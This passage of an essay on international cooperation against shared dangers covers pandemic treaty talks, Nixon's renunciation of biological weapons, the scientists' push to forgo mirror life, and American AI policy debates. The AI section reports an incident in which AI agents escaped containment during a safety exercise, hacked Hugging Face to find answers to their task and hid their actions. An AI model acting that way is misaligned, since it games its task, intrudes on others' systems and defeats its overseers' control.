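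Countries also competed for influence. Russia named its vaccine Sputnik V after the satellite that embarrassed the United States in 1957. China sent vaccines to dozens of countries and pledged two billion dollars towards the global response as the United States was breaking with the WHO. *Strengthening the COVID-19 pandemic response, global leadership, and international cooperation* takes this contrast as a sign that governments had put national interests first. Much of this competition was useful, since a country that received Chinese doses was better protected whatever China's motives.

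Reuters reported in 2024 that the American military had run a secret social media campaign to discredit China's COVID-19 vaccine in the Philippines, where China was the main early supplier. The campaign ran from 2020 into 2021, and the country had one of the highest death rates in its region. Nobody knows how many Filipinos the campaign persuaded. But it went beyond a failure to cooperate, because one government tried to weaken other people's defence against a disease to hurt a rival's reputation.

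### The Pandemic Agreement

Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, proposed a pandemic treaty in December 2020. *The international treaty for pandemic preparedness and response* notes that leaders of 26 countries supported it in March 2021, but the leaders of the United States, China and Russia did not join them.

More than three years of negotiations followed. On 19 May 2025 a committee of the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, approved the WHO Pandemic Agreement by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it the next day, according to the WHO. *Nations Unite on a Historic WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Jahic, 2026) calls the vote almost unanimous, though nearly 60 of the WHO's 194 members took no part in it.

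On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from the WHO and ended its part in talks on a pandemic treaty. The order blamed the organisation for mishandling COVID-19 and complained that the United States paid far more than China, a rival with a much larger population. The withdrawal took effect in January 2026.

The agreement is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign or ratify it until the Assembly adopts an annex on its hardest part, the exchange of pathogens for vaccines.

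### Trading viruses for vaccines

Suppose a new virus starts killing people in a country with no vaccine industry. The country's doctors take samples, and a laboratory sequences the virus's genome. Companies abroad need the samples and the sequence to design tests and vaccines. Once the country has handed them over, it has nothing left to bargain with, and the companies may sell their first year's output to richer customers.

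Indonesia faced this problem with bird flu in the mid-2000s. *Stretching health diplomacy beyond 'Global' problem solving* describes how the country stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's influenza network and claimed them as its sovereign property. The dispute led in 2011 to a WHO scheme under which vaccine makers that receive flu samples promise some of their products in return. The annex is supposed to do something similar for other diseases.

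1. A country that finds a dangerous pathogen quickly shares samples and sequences through laboratories and databases that meet WHO standards.
2. Each sample carries an identifier, which stays attached to any sequence made from it, so that others can trace where the material came from and who has used it.
3. A manufacturer that takes part signs a legally binding contract with the WHO.
4. In a pandemic emergency, the manufacturer aims to make 20 per cent of its output available to the WHO as it is produced. It donates at least half of that share and sells the rest at an affordable price.
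5. The WHO distributes these products according to need.

A factory making 100 million doses a month would therefore set aside 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. The main agreement already contains the percentages, but governments disagree about how to make sure companies deliver.

The Africa Group, which represents African countries in the talks, wants countries or regions to hold the samples and raw data themselves. Under its "federated model", a company would have to accept legal obligations before getting access to either. The European Union proposes a "hybrid model" that would link existing laboratories and databases, with different terms for different kinds of user. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for a German political foundation, describes the dispute over when users' obligations should begin. More than 80 countries supported standard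 contracts that would bind users from the outset. The EU and other industrialised countries replied that full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow it down, burden small companies and encourage others to bypass the system.

Bypassing it might be easy, because a genetic sequence is a file that anyone can copy. The American company Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020 from a sequence that Chinese scientists had put online. In November 2026, Pakistan's delegate countered that being able to find a sequence somewhere is not the same as having timely and lawful access to it, and that countries will share more readily "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

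Like the 1946 dispute over the bomb, this one is about who moves first. A country that shares a pathogen first has to trust companies to deliver vaccines later, while a company that signs first takes on obligations for a product that may never exist. Algeria, speaking for the Africa Group, rejected a system of "access by design and benefit by convenience". The stakes are lower than they were for the bomb, because the side that moves first risks a bad deal rather than military defeat. Still, people who remember waiting for vaccines in 2021 have good reason to want a written commitment to deliver them.

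The division is mainly over who receives scarce medicine and who pays for it, and it does not follow the rivalry between great powers. The Group for Equity, which generally supports stronger obligations, includes China, India and Brazil, all of which make vaccines. Sears's theory therefore explains little of this conflict.

Governments missed their first deadline for the Pandemic Agreement's PABS annex in May 2026 and extended it by a year. The next round of talks, in July, ended without a breakthrough, according to BSS's *Pandemic treaty talks roll on into September* (2026). In September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", but *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that delegates saw their positions coming closer. After a two-week session that ended on 13 November, they again promised to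 finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Nobody in these talks disputes that pandemics are a threat to humanity. The United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), the draft of a declaration that world leaders adopted in September, recognises that the international spread of disease is "a global threat". Despite this agreement, countries have not settled who gets the first doses.

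### Failure without a prize

Pandemics rule out the strongest version of the prize argument, the claim that states would cooperate against a common danger if it were useless to them. COVID-19 was useless to every state, yet China and the United States still argued over its name. The record gives some support to writers who attribute failures to cooperate to the system of sovereign states or to how government institutions define a problem.

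A defender of the argument can reply that governments hoarded vaccines, masks and ventilators, but none tried to acquire more of the disease or feared a rival that had more of it. Even selfish measures usually helped other countries a little, because a person who avoids infection at home cannot carry the virus abroad. When the talks on the bomb failed, the two sides went on to build tens of thousands of warheads. The failure to cooperate on COVID-19 left many people without protection, but it gave no government a reason to spread the virus.

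The reply is sound but not strong evidence, since almost any theory would predict that governments do not want their citizens to fall ill. It supports the narrower claim that a prize changes what states compete for. States may compete to produce a hazard that comes with a prize. Otherwise they compete over defences, credit and blame, which can waste time and cause many deaths but does not directly add to the hazard.

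Even this narrower claim has exceptions. States have developed diseases as weapons, and scientists who study dangerous viruses to prepare for them can release one by accident. Some people believe COVID-19 began that way, and its origin remains disputed. The United States and Russia still keep samples of the smallpox virus. Their scientists worked together to eradicate the disease, but Sandakhchiev writes in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks* that even then each side suspected the other might turn the research into a weapon.

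## Biological weapons and mirror life

A natural virus doesn't make any state stronger, but governments have bred germs as weapons in the hope of gaining power. The American programme began during the Second World War. By 1969 the army had two germs meant to kill people (anthrax and tularemia), three meant to make them too ill to fight, and two fungi that ruin wheat and rice. That November, President Richard Nixon gave up all of them, although no treaty required it and no other country had promised anything in return.

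More recently, biologists have asked one another not to build mirror life, a kind of organism that does not yet exist. Like Nixon with biological weapons, they could have pursued the prize but judged it too small to justify the danger. The Soviet government decided that the weapons Nixon rejected were worth the danger.

### The review of 1969

Chemical and biological weapons had become an embarrassment by the time Nixon took office. In March 1968, thousands of sheep had died near an army proving ground in Utah after a nerve gas test. American troops were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Members of Congress wanted to know what the policy was, and nobody had reviewed it thoroughly for more than fifteen years. According to the summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird,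 recommended an immediate review. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, then proposed a study of the whole policy.

The military case for germ weapons was deterrence. If an enemy spread anthrax over American troops, the United States could do the same in return. But sunlight, heat and wind affect how many germs survive and where they land, so a commander could not predict how many people would fall ill. Those who did would fall ill days later, too late to stop an attack. Nuclear weapons were also a far more certain way to retaliate, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled Nixon saying that the country would use them to answer a germ attack.

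However, part of the worry was that the weapons could work. In trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, the American military had shown that a single aircraft could spread an agent over a very large area. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, argued that perfecting such weapons was against the country's interest because it would show much weaker states how to kill huge numbers of people cheaply. Few countries can afford the reactors or enrichment plants needed for an atomic bomb, but germ weapons require fermenters and some trained microbiologists.

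On this reasoning, germ weapons put the United States at a disadvantage against its rivals. It was already one of the few countries that could destroy another's cities, and it benefited from the high cost of acquiring that ability.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff still wanted to keep a biological capability, but Laird and the president's science advisers favoured ending it. On 25 November Nixon announced that the country would destroy its biological weapons and limit itself to defensive research, such as work on vaccines. Three months later he extended the policy to toxins, the poisons that living things make. According to the Nixon Foundation (2012), he also converted Fort Detrick, the centre of the weapons research, to cancer research. The army still kept a laboratory there for defence against germs.

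Nixon treated chemical weapons differently from biological ones, promising only that the United States would not use them first. The army, which had a clearer use for chemical weapons, kept tens of thousands of tons. If Soviet troops attacked with nerve gas in Europe and the Americans could not reply in kind, only the Americans would have to fight in masks and rubber suits. The United States did not agree to abolish its chemical weapons until the 1990s.

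After the same review, the president gave up biological weapons, which his generals could hardly use, but kept usable chemical weapons. This is good evidence for the prize argument, because the rivalry with the Soviet Union was the same in both decisions. However, chemical weapons were also less dangerous to keep, since nerve gas disperses and cannot start an epidemic.

### A treaty without inspectors

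Britain proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons in 1968. The Soviet Union wanted to deal with chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped that demand in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes. When Nixon sent it to the Senate in August 1972, he said it would improve the security of the United States and the world, according to the Nixon Foundation, but in private he dismissed it as a silly treaty that meant nothing.

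The convention gives nobody the right to inspect a laboratory. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. Inspection would have been difficult anyway because a fermenter with a peaceful use can also make a weapon, a problem shared by the nuclear plants of 1946. A state can also destroy its whole stock and later grow another from a single vial.

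The American government could accept the treaty's weaknesses because it had already given up its own germ weapons and still had nuclear weapons. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would have lost very little by joining the treaty.

The Soviet Union did cheat. After signing, it built up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Biopreparat and the military's own laboratories came to employ tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox and tried to produce strains that resisted antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

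Western governments had suspected a secret programme but learned its size only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union could also destroy its rival with nuclear missiles, so Nixon's reason for thinking biological weapons unnecessary applied equally to the Soviets. The Soviet programme continued partly because officials did not believe the Americans had stopped. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated to the United States in 1992, said he had believed in a hidden American programme until he visited the American sites.

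Some scientists also stood to gain from the work. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make much better weapons. Military money helped to rebuild Soviet genetics, which the agronomist Trofim Lysenko had wrecked with Stalin's support. Sears gives a lot of weight to domestic groups like this one.

Two governments with comparable nuclear arsenals therefore valued the same weapon very differently, which shows that a weapon's strategic value cannot be judged from its danger alone. American restraint may even have made the weapon more attractive, since a state that cheated on the treaty could expect to be the only great power with a modern germ arsenal. The difference stayed hidden for most of two decades because both governments had made the same promise and nobody could check whether they were keeping it.

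Attempts to add inspections have failed. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. On 7 December 2026 Guterres told a working group of the convention's members that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

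### National interest and the biological weapons treaty

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells use this history to argue that a national framing can lead to restraint. In their account, states dismantled their biological programmes because of national security calculations and only later negotiated the convention. They say the United States stopped to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and that this lowered the absolute risk of biological attack worldwide. They think governments could deal with other shared dangers in the same order, because it is easier to get one state to act than to start a multilateral effort.

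Sears made the convention one of three case studies in his dissertation, alongside atomic energy and AI, and counted it as a success. In his theory, success requires the humanity framing to prevail. Nixon used that framing in public, saying in his announcement that mankind already held too many of the seeds of its own destruction. But the main arguments in the review were about how little the weapons added to American strength and who else might acquire them.

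Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore explain the American decision better. Sears's three variables still fit it fairly well: the nuclear balance was stable, the weapons had few powerful defenders at home, and the president thought they were useless.

Neither account works well for the Soviet Union. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's order of events holds for the United States, and for Britain, which had given up its offensive programme in the 1950s. But the Soviet Union signed the convention first and then expanded its programme. It is hard to argue that the risk of biological attack fell during the 1970s and 1980s, when one superpower was secretly producing anthrax. The claim that risk fell is more plausible over a longer period, since the convention made these weapons disreputable and most states have never built them. Soviet cheating is also a problem for Sears's account, as Belfield pointed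 out, because the consensus between the great powers existed only on paper.

The United States and the Soviet Union both put their own security first. The United States gave up its germ weapons while the Soviet Union built more, because only the Soviet leaders seem to have believed these weapons made them safer.

### How a mirror organism would work

Many molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its DNA and RNA from "right-handed" components and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. In a mirror organism, all of these would be reversed. Evolution could not turn existing life into mirror life, because it works in small steps and all of these components would have to be reversed at once.

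However, chemists might be able to build one. They can already make fairly long mirror-image strands of DNA and some large mirror proteins. Other researchers are trying to assemble ordinary living cells from non-living parts. If they succeed, someone could use the same method with mirror-image parts to make a living mirror bacterium. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) says this may be possible in 10 to 30 years.

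*Confronting risks of mirror life*, a paper by thirty-eight scientists published in *Science* in December 2024, describes what might follow if mirror organisms were created (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024). Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a defence that fits an ordinary bacterium may not fit its mirror image, just as a right-hand glove does not fit a left hand. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that the immune system needs to examine, and did not reliably cause the body to make antibodies.

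Ordinary bacteria regularly get into the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system usually clears them. Mirror bacteria might get in the same way and then multiply unchecked. Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. They might also find enough food, because common bacteria such as *E. coli* can grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, and people could engineer a mirror version to consume ordinary sugar. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

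Scientists could make a mirror organism in a laboratory dependent on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, so that it would starve if it escaped. But it might evolve out of that dependence, and anyone who obtained it could remove the safeguard fairly easily. Mirror antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and some fields, but nobody could deploy them across every ecosystem.

### What the scientists would give up

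According to Think Global Health, the signatories included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and some had spent years working towards the technology. They came from several countries, including China and the United States. Most had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk.

They proposed that nobody should create a mirror organism, even one with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence shows that it would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They said funders should refuse to pay for research aimed at creating one. They also wanted to stop people from making two important components, a complete mirror genome and a set of mirror proteins large enough to build a cell. They added that governments might monitor purchases of the chemical building blocks for mirror DNA and RNA.

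Most related research would continue. Adamala and colleagues wanted no new restrictions on making mirror molecules for medicine or research, as long as the goal is not a mirror bacterium. Enzymes in the body break down mirror molecules much more slowly than ordinary ones, so a mirror drug might last longer and provoke less of an immune reaction. Much of the research on ordinary synthetic cells would also continue. Mirror bacteria could help manufacture mirror drugs, but chemists can make the drugs in other ways, so Adamala and colleagues judged that society would lose little by giving up the bacteria.

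The proposal resembles the American plan of 1946, which also tried to separate dangerous activities from safe ones. The separation is easier in mirror biology because the useful product is a molecule that cannot reproduce, and making a dangerous living cell would add little benefit.

### From warnings to funding rules

A group of scientists warned about mirror organisms in *Science* as early as 1992, but funders later supported the research. According to *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026), the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a group that hoped to "design, construct and safely deploy" mirror cells. China's main science foundation supported work on a mirror version of the system that turns genes into proteins, and the European Commission funded a consortium with similar goals. Laboratories have since scaled back or abandoned these projects, and the signatories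 believe nobody is now trying to make a mirror bacterium.

In 2025, participants at a biotechnology conference at Asilomar, California, signed a statement saying that mirror life should not be created unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life. Britain's main research funder took the milder step of adding mirror biology to its list of research that people might misuse.

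The Trump administration went further in July 2026. Its *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classes the creation of mirror organisms as "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more harmful, and bars federal money for it. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The administration justified the prohibitions mainly by the danger that such research poses to Americans and to national security, so a national framing led to restraint, as it had in 1969.

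The ban applies only to federal money. The administration acknowledged that it could not stop all such work by American organisations unless Congress acted. Research done purely on computers remains allowed unless it involves foreign countries or institutions that the government distrusts. By September no government had passed a law against creating mirror life, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), and scientists disagreed about whether to ban it at this stage.

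The American policy's many critics mostly object to its treatment of ordinary pathogens. The Huxiu article quotes Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, who says the policy is meant to have a chilling effect on all research into infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology said that it would "impede our ability as a nation" to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The policy therefore includes a prohibition that barely affects biologists' work along with others that they think will seriously hinder it.

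### Disputes over the risk and the limits

John Glass, a synthetic biologist who signed the 2024 warning, said in 2025 that almost everyone agrees creating mirror life would be a very bad idea. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that preventing it is proving harder than one might think. One reason is that nobody knows how large the danger is.

Most of the evidence is indirect, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against it. The claim that it would escape the immune system is less certain. Some researchers point out that the sugar chains that help the immune system tell the body's own cells from foreign ones occur naturally in both left- and right-handed forms. They argue that the body might therefore recognise more of a mirror bacterium than the warning suggests.

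Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, told Ireland that scientists could settle much of this with modest laboratory experiments. The centre has listed experiments that would not bring anyone closer to building the organism.

A second dispute is about the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes make proteins in every cell, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins much more cheaply than chemists can now, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. In 2022 Ting Zhu's laboratory in China used a mirror enzyme to produce the long RNA molecules that form much of a ribosome. Zhu has defended this kind of research and distinguishes it from creating a living organism. Fady would rather nobody made mirror ribosomes, but could accept their use outside cells if nobody ever put one into a living organism. People in biotechnology and medicine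 worry that broad limits would prevent valuable treatments.

Others think it is too early for rules. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe, a research institute, replied that they should say what signs would show that the time has come, and who is responsible for watching for them. In RAND's discussions, many experts at first thought self-regulation might be enough. After working through scenarios of how mirror life might come about, many of them decided that existing controls were too weak.

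### Why restraint was easier

The benefits of mirror life are small, most of them are available without the hazard, and few people had invested in it when the warning appeared. Any of these conditions might explain why so many scientists agreed to give it up.

Biological weapons help to separate these factors. The United States spent more than 25 years on its programme and built laboratories, a factory and a stockpile, but Nixon still ended it. Heavy investment therefore does not always produce the lock-in that Rendall describes for nuclear weapons. Investment may have mattered less here because germs had become so unimportant to American military planning. They added so little mainly because the country had nuclear weapons, which were hardly a safe substitute. This makes it harder to separate the effects of the small prize and the substitute.

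Having a substitute is probably the most important of the three for mirror life. If mirror bacteria were the only way to make a valuable cancer drug, the signatories would have found it harder to call the benefits limited. The argument over ribosomes shows that disagreement arises when the useful technology is closer to the dangerous one, even though no industry depends on either.

Early timing also helped. The American grant of 2019 was little more than one per cent of what NASA spent on DART. The people who gave up the goal lost years of work, but they had no factories to close and few employees to dismiss. If companies start earning large sums from mirror drugs, they will have more reason to resist limits on the next steps.

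No state has had to decide whether it wants mirror bacteria as a weapon. Most governments would see little use in a germ that might kill their own people and crops, but Soviet leaders accepted risks that Nixon thought pointless. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* notes that some laboratories had stated the goal of building a mirror cell. The strategy aims for a world in which everyone able to create mirror life chooses not to. RAND has considered banning mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention, but the convention would still have no inspectors to check compliance.

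## AI in American policy debate

Biologists could give up mirror bacteria with little loss because nobody was making or selling them. But AI is already a large industry, and many American officials expect it to determine which country will be the most powerful. Others in Washington want to ban the most advanced AI because they fear humans could lose control of it and die in large numbers.

All of these people are looking at the same technology and the same main rival, China. If they describe AI in opposite ways, the difference must come from something else, such as their jobs, their politics or how dangerous they think AI is.

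### What the United States hopes to gain

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, treated AI as a strategic asset in the rivalry with China. In 2024 another body that advises Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, the programme would aim to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person.

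AI companies describe the prize in similar terms. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's March 2025 advice to the White House, in which the company warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Both companies were answering a request for ideas on a national AI plan and had a commercial interest in light regulation.

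The White House published its AI plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. The administration expected the country with the largest AI industry to set the world's technical standards and to gain economically and militarily. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President J.D. Vance had said that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. In the same speech he warned that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armies and spy agencies.

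The argument that the United States must beat China in AI does not always prevail. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and supporters warned that without it the country would lose the AI arms race to China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many senators were worried about child safety and states' rights, so the vote is weak evidence of their views on human survival. But they did put other concerns ahead of the race.

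The armed forces have gone further than Congress. In its AI strategy of January 2026, the Pentagon stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). In AI research, "alignment" means getting a system to pursue the goals its makers intend. If the Pentagon used the word that way, its strategy is the clearest official example of the prize argument's fifth step, in which leaders give less weight to the hazard because they expect a large advantage. In June, the president issued a memorandum directing the Pentagon to bring the most advanced models to soldiers and intelligence analysts faster.

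Other advisers want both to secure the prize and to avoid the danger. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, summarises a 2026 RAND paper whose recommended strategy would "secure U.S. geopolitical advantage and ensure humanity's survival with agency". RAND's researchers do not say which aim should take priority if the two conflict. They want the government to spend money now on AI safety, on finding out what other countries are building, on ways to verify agreements and on emergency plans, so that a later president could choose either to race or to stop.

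The RAND paper compares seven strategies, including American dominance, building safe superintelligence jointly with China, and a verified worldwide halt. In another, the United States would stop its own most advanced work and use its power to prevent foreign programmes or, if necessary, destroy them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a related proposal, in which rivals deter each other by threatening sabotage. RAND's researchers think the right choice depends on things nobody yet knows, such as how close the danger is and whether one country could keep a decisive lead.

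Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks current American policy mostly follows the strategy RAND calls "acceleration", which relies on markets and competition to make AI safe along the way. He compares this approach to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes.

Even a purely national view of AI need not favour racing. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, also published by RAND, argue that an all-out race to AGI would endanger American national security. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* objects to the idea of a sprint to a finish line and recommends a "marathon" to spread AI through the economy. These analysts put the United States first, as the two commissions did, but disagree with them about what would benefit it.

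### A bill to ban superintelligence

By the summer of 2026, people who saw AI as a threat to humanity could point to real accidents. In one, more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide their actions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

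Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced their bill on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they describe a bill that would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and could review models. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare the prison terms to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

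These would be extraordinary measures in the Copenhagen School's sense, and Sanders justified them by saying that the future of humanity could not be left to a handful of technology oligarchs. Casar spoke instead of the risk to "the security, freedom, and lives of Americans". The bill's definition of superintelligence covers both concerns, because it includes AI that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Casar and the Pentagon both want to protect Americans, but Casar sees the threat as AI itself, while the Pentagon sees it as a rival that builds AI faster.

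The sponsors would respond to foreign competition by making a worldwide ban the aim of American policy and pursuing it through treaties, work with allies and export controls. But their summary does not make the American pause conditional on China's agreement. If China kept building, the United States would suffer a strategic loss that, according to the prize argument, governments refuse to accept.

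The bill tries to separate a dangerous kind of AI from the rest, as the Acheson-Lilienthal board did for atomic energy, but the boundary is much less clear because the bill defines superintelligence by what a system can do, not by a physical material like uranium. The definition covers any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The best models of 2026 already match people at many kinds of office work, so a court might find that companies are already selling superintelligence.

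Opponents also point to the benefits the country would lose. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, replied that more capable AI could speed up medicine and research, raise productivity and lower families' costs (ITIF (2026)). Few of these benefits are a prize in the strict sense, because a cancer drug discovered in Boston does not make China weaker. But a government might reject the ban to keep them even if it had no rivals. Fossil fuels raised the same difficulty, since cost alone could explain much of the reluctance to give them up.

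*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight, including some from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. These industry leaders therefore want more regulation than the president does, which would be surprising if owners' interests alone determined positions on regulation. Like DuPont in the 1980s, they may hope for rules that also bind their competitors. This doesn't mean they want a ban, but several of the industry's employees do. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, thinks an "existential catastrophe for humanity" is the most likely outcome of the current course.

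Some politicians in both parties are concerned about superintelligence. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill with one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. It would set up a programme to test advanced AI and help Congress judge whether such systems could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence. Officials would also draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, and the U.S. Senate's text of the bill lists nationalisation among them. A government that nationalised its AI companies could shut down their most dangerous work or use them to run the Manhattan Project that the commission wanted.

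Sanders had tried a less direct approach in March 2026 with a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would also have restricted exports of advanced chips to countries without laws against AI's existential risks. The United States would then have used access to its chips to make other countries regulate AI, much as members of the Montreal Protocol used access to their markets.

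### Threats and risks in 25 texts

Individual speeches and bills can only illustrate the two framings. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells looked for a pattern in 25 texts from three groups: American government bodies, scientists and technical organisations, and the news outlets CNN and *The New York Times*. They labelled passages with thirty codes, such as "risk", "adversary" and "militarization", taking the first codes from securitization theory and adding others after an initial reading. They then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together, and read the passages to interpret the counts.

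Policy texts can treat AI as a security matter in two ways, as a threat or as a risk. In a threat-based text, an enemy is about to do harm, so the country needs urgent and exceptional measures. In a risk-based text, harm may arise from many causes and officials have to keep reducing it, for instance through testing and reporting rules. For example, an official who warns that China will use AI to attack the power grid is describing a threat, while one who wants grid operators to test their AI systems before using them is describing a risk.

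The National Security Commission's 2019 report and the executive order on AI that President Joe Biden signed in 2023 framed AI differently. "Militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of all codes in the commission's report and 1.60 per cent in the order, while "regulation" made up 3.34 and 20.32 per cent. The commission referred to China 696 times. Both documents aimed to protect national security, but they differed mainly over the source of danger. The commission worried most about an adversary, while Biden's officials worried most about accidents and misuse. A 2020 Congressional Research Service report on AI and national security focused on military matters even more than the commission did, with 43.7 per cent of its codes under "militarization".

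Scientists and technical experts mostly wrote about humanity as a whole. Their texts included the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists. Even articles that dismissed the risk of extinction usually described lesser dangers to people everywhere. Exceptions included Project 2025, a programme that conservative groups wrote for the next Republican president, and an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner.

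The two vocabularies hardly overlapped. Across the whole collection, "militarization" appeared with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic", while "control" appeared with "catastrophic" 41 times and with "adversary" 13 times. People who wrote about military uses of AI were apparently thinking about enemies, while those who wrote about catastrophe were thinking about keeping AI under control.

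Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that these differences come from the institutions' duties. Congress had asked the commission to study national security, so its members could be expected to write about defence. The International Dialogues bring together Chinese and Western scientists, who could not easily sign a statement that named China as the enemy. The president's politics may also matter, since most threat-based documents date from Trump's first term and more of the risk-based ones from Biden's. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call the evidence for this inconclusive, partly because an order that Trump signed in 2020 took the risk-based approach.

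The study has other weaknesses. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose the texts themselves, though they tried to include some with conflicting views. They do not report checking whether a second reader would have applied the codes the same way. Long documents contribute far more codes to the totals than one-sentence statements. Most importantly for the prize argument, they studied what speakers wrote, so their results cannot show whether anyone was persuaded.

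AI improved enormously between 2019 and 2023, which should have made the prize look larger, yet Biden's order contained much less talk of military rivalry than the commission's report. This counts against the idea that a larger prize automatically produces a more national framing. But Biden had also restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so the order alone is weak evidence of how his administration as a whole framed AI.

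Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025 and three days later signed his own, on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Policy shifted with the new president while the strategic prize stayed the same, which fits the weight Sears gives to leaders' beliefs.

### Sears's verdict and Aschenbrenner's essay

Sears counted AI among the failures of macrosecuritization. He argued that states had long treated it as a technology for national supremacy, and that warnings on behalf of humanity had not displaced that view. But he finished his dissertation in 2023, before Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence and AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. His verdict on AI is provisional because the dispute is still going on, whereas the Baruch Plan had failed decades before he judged it.

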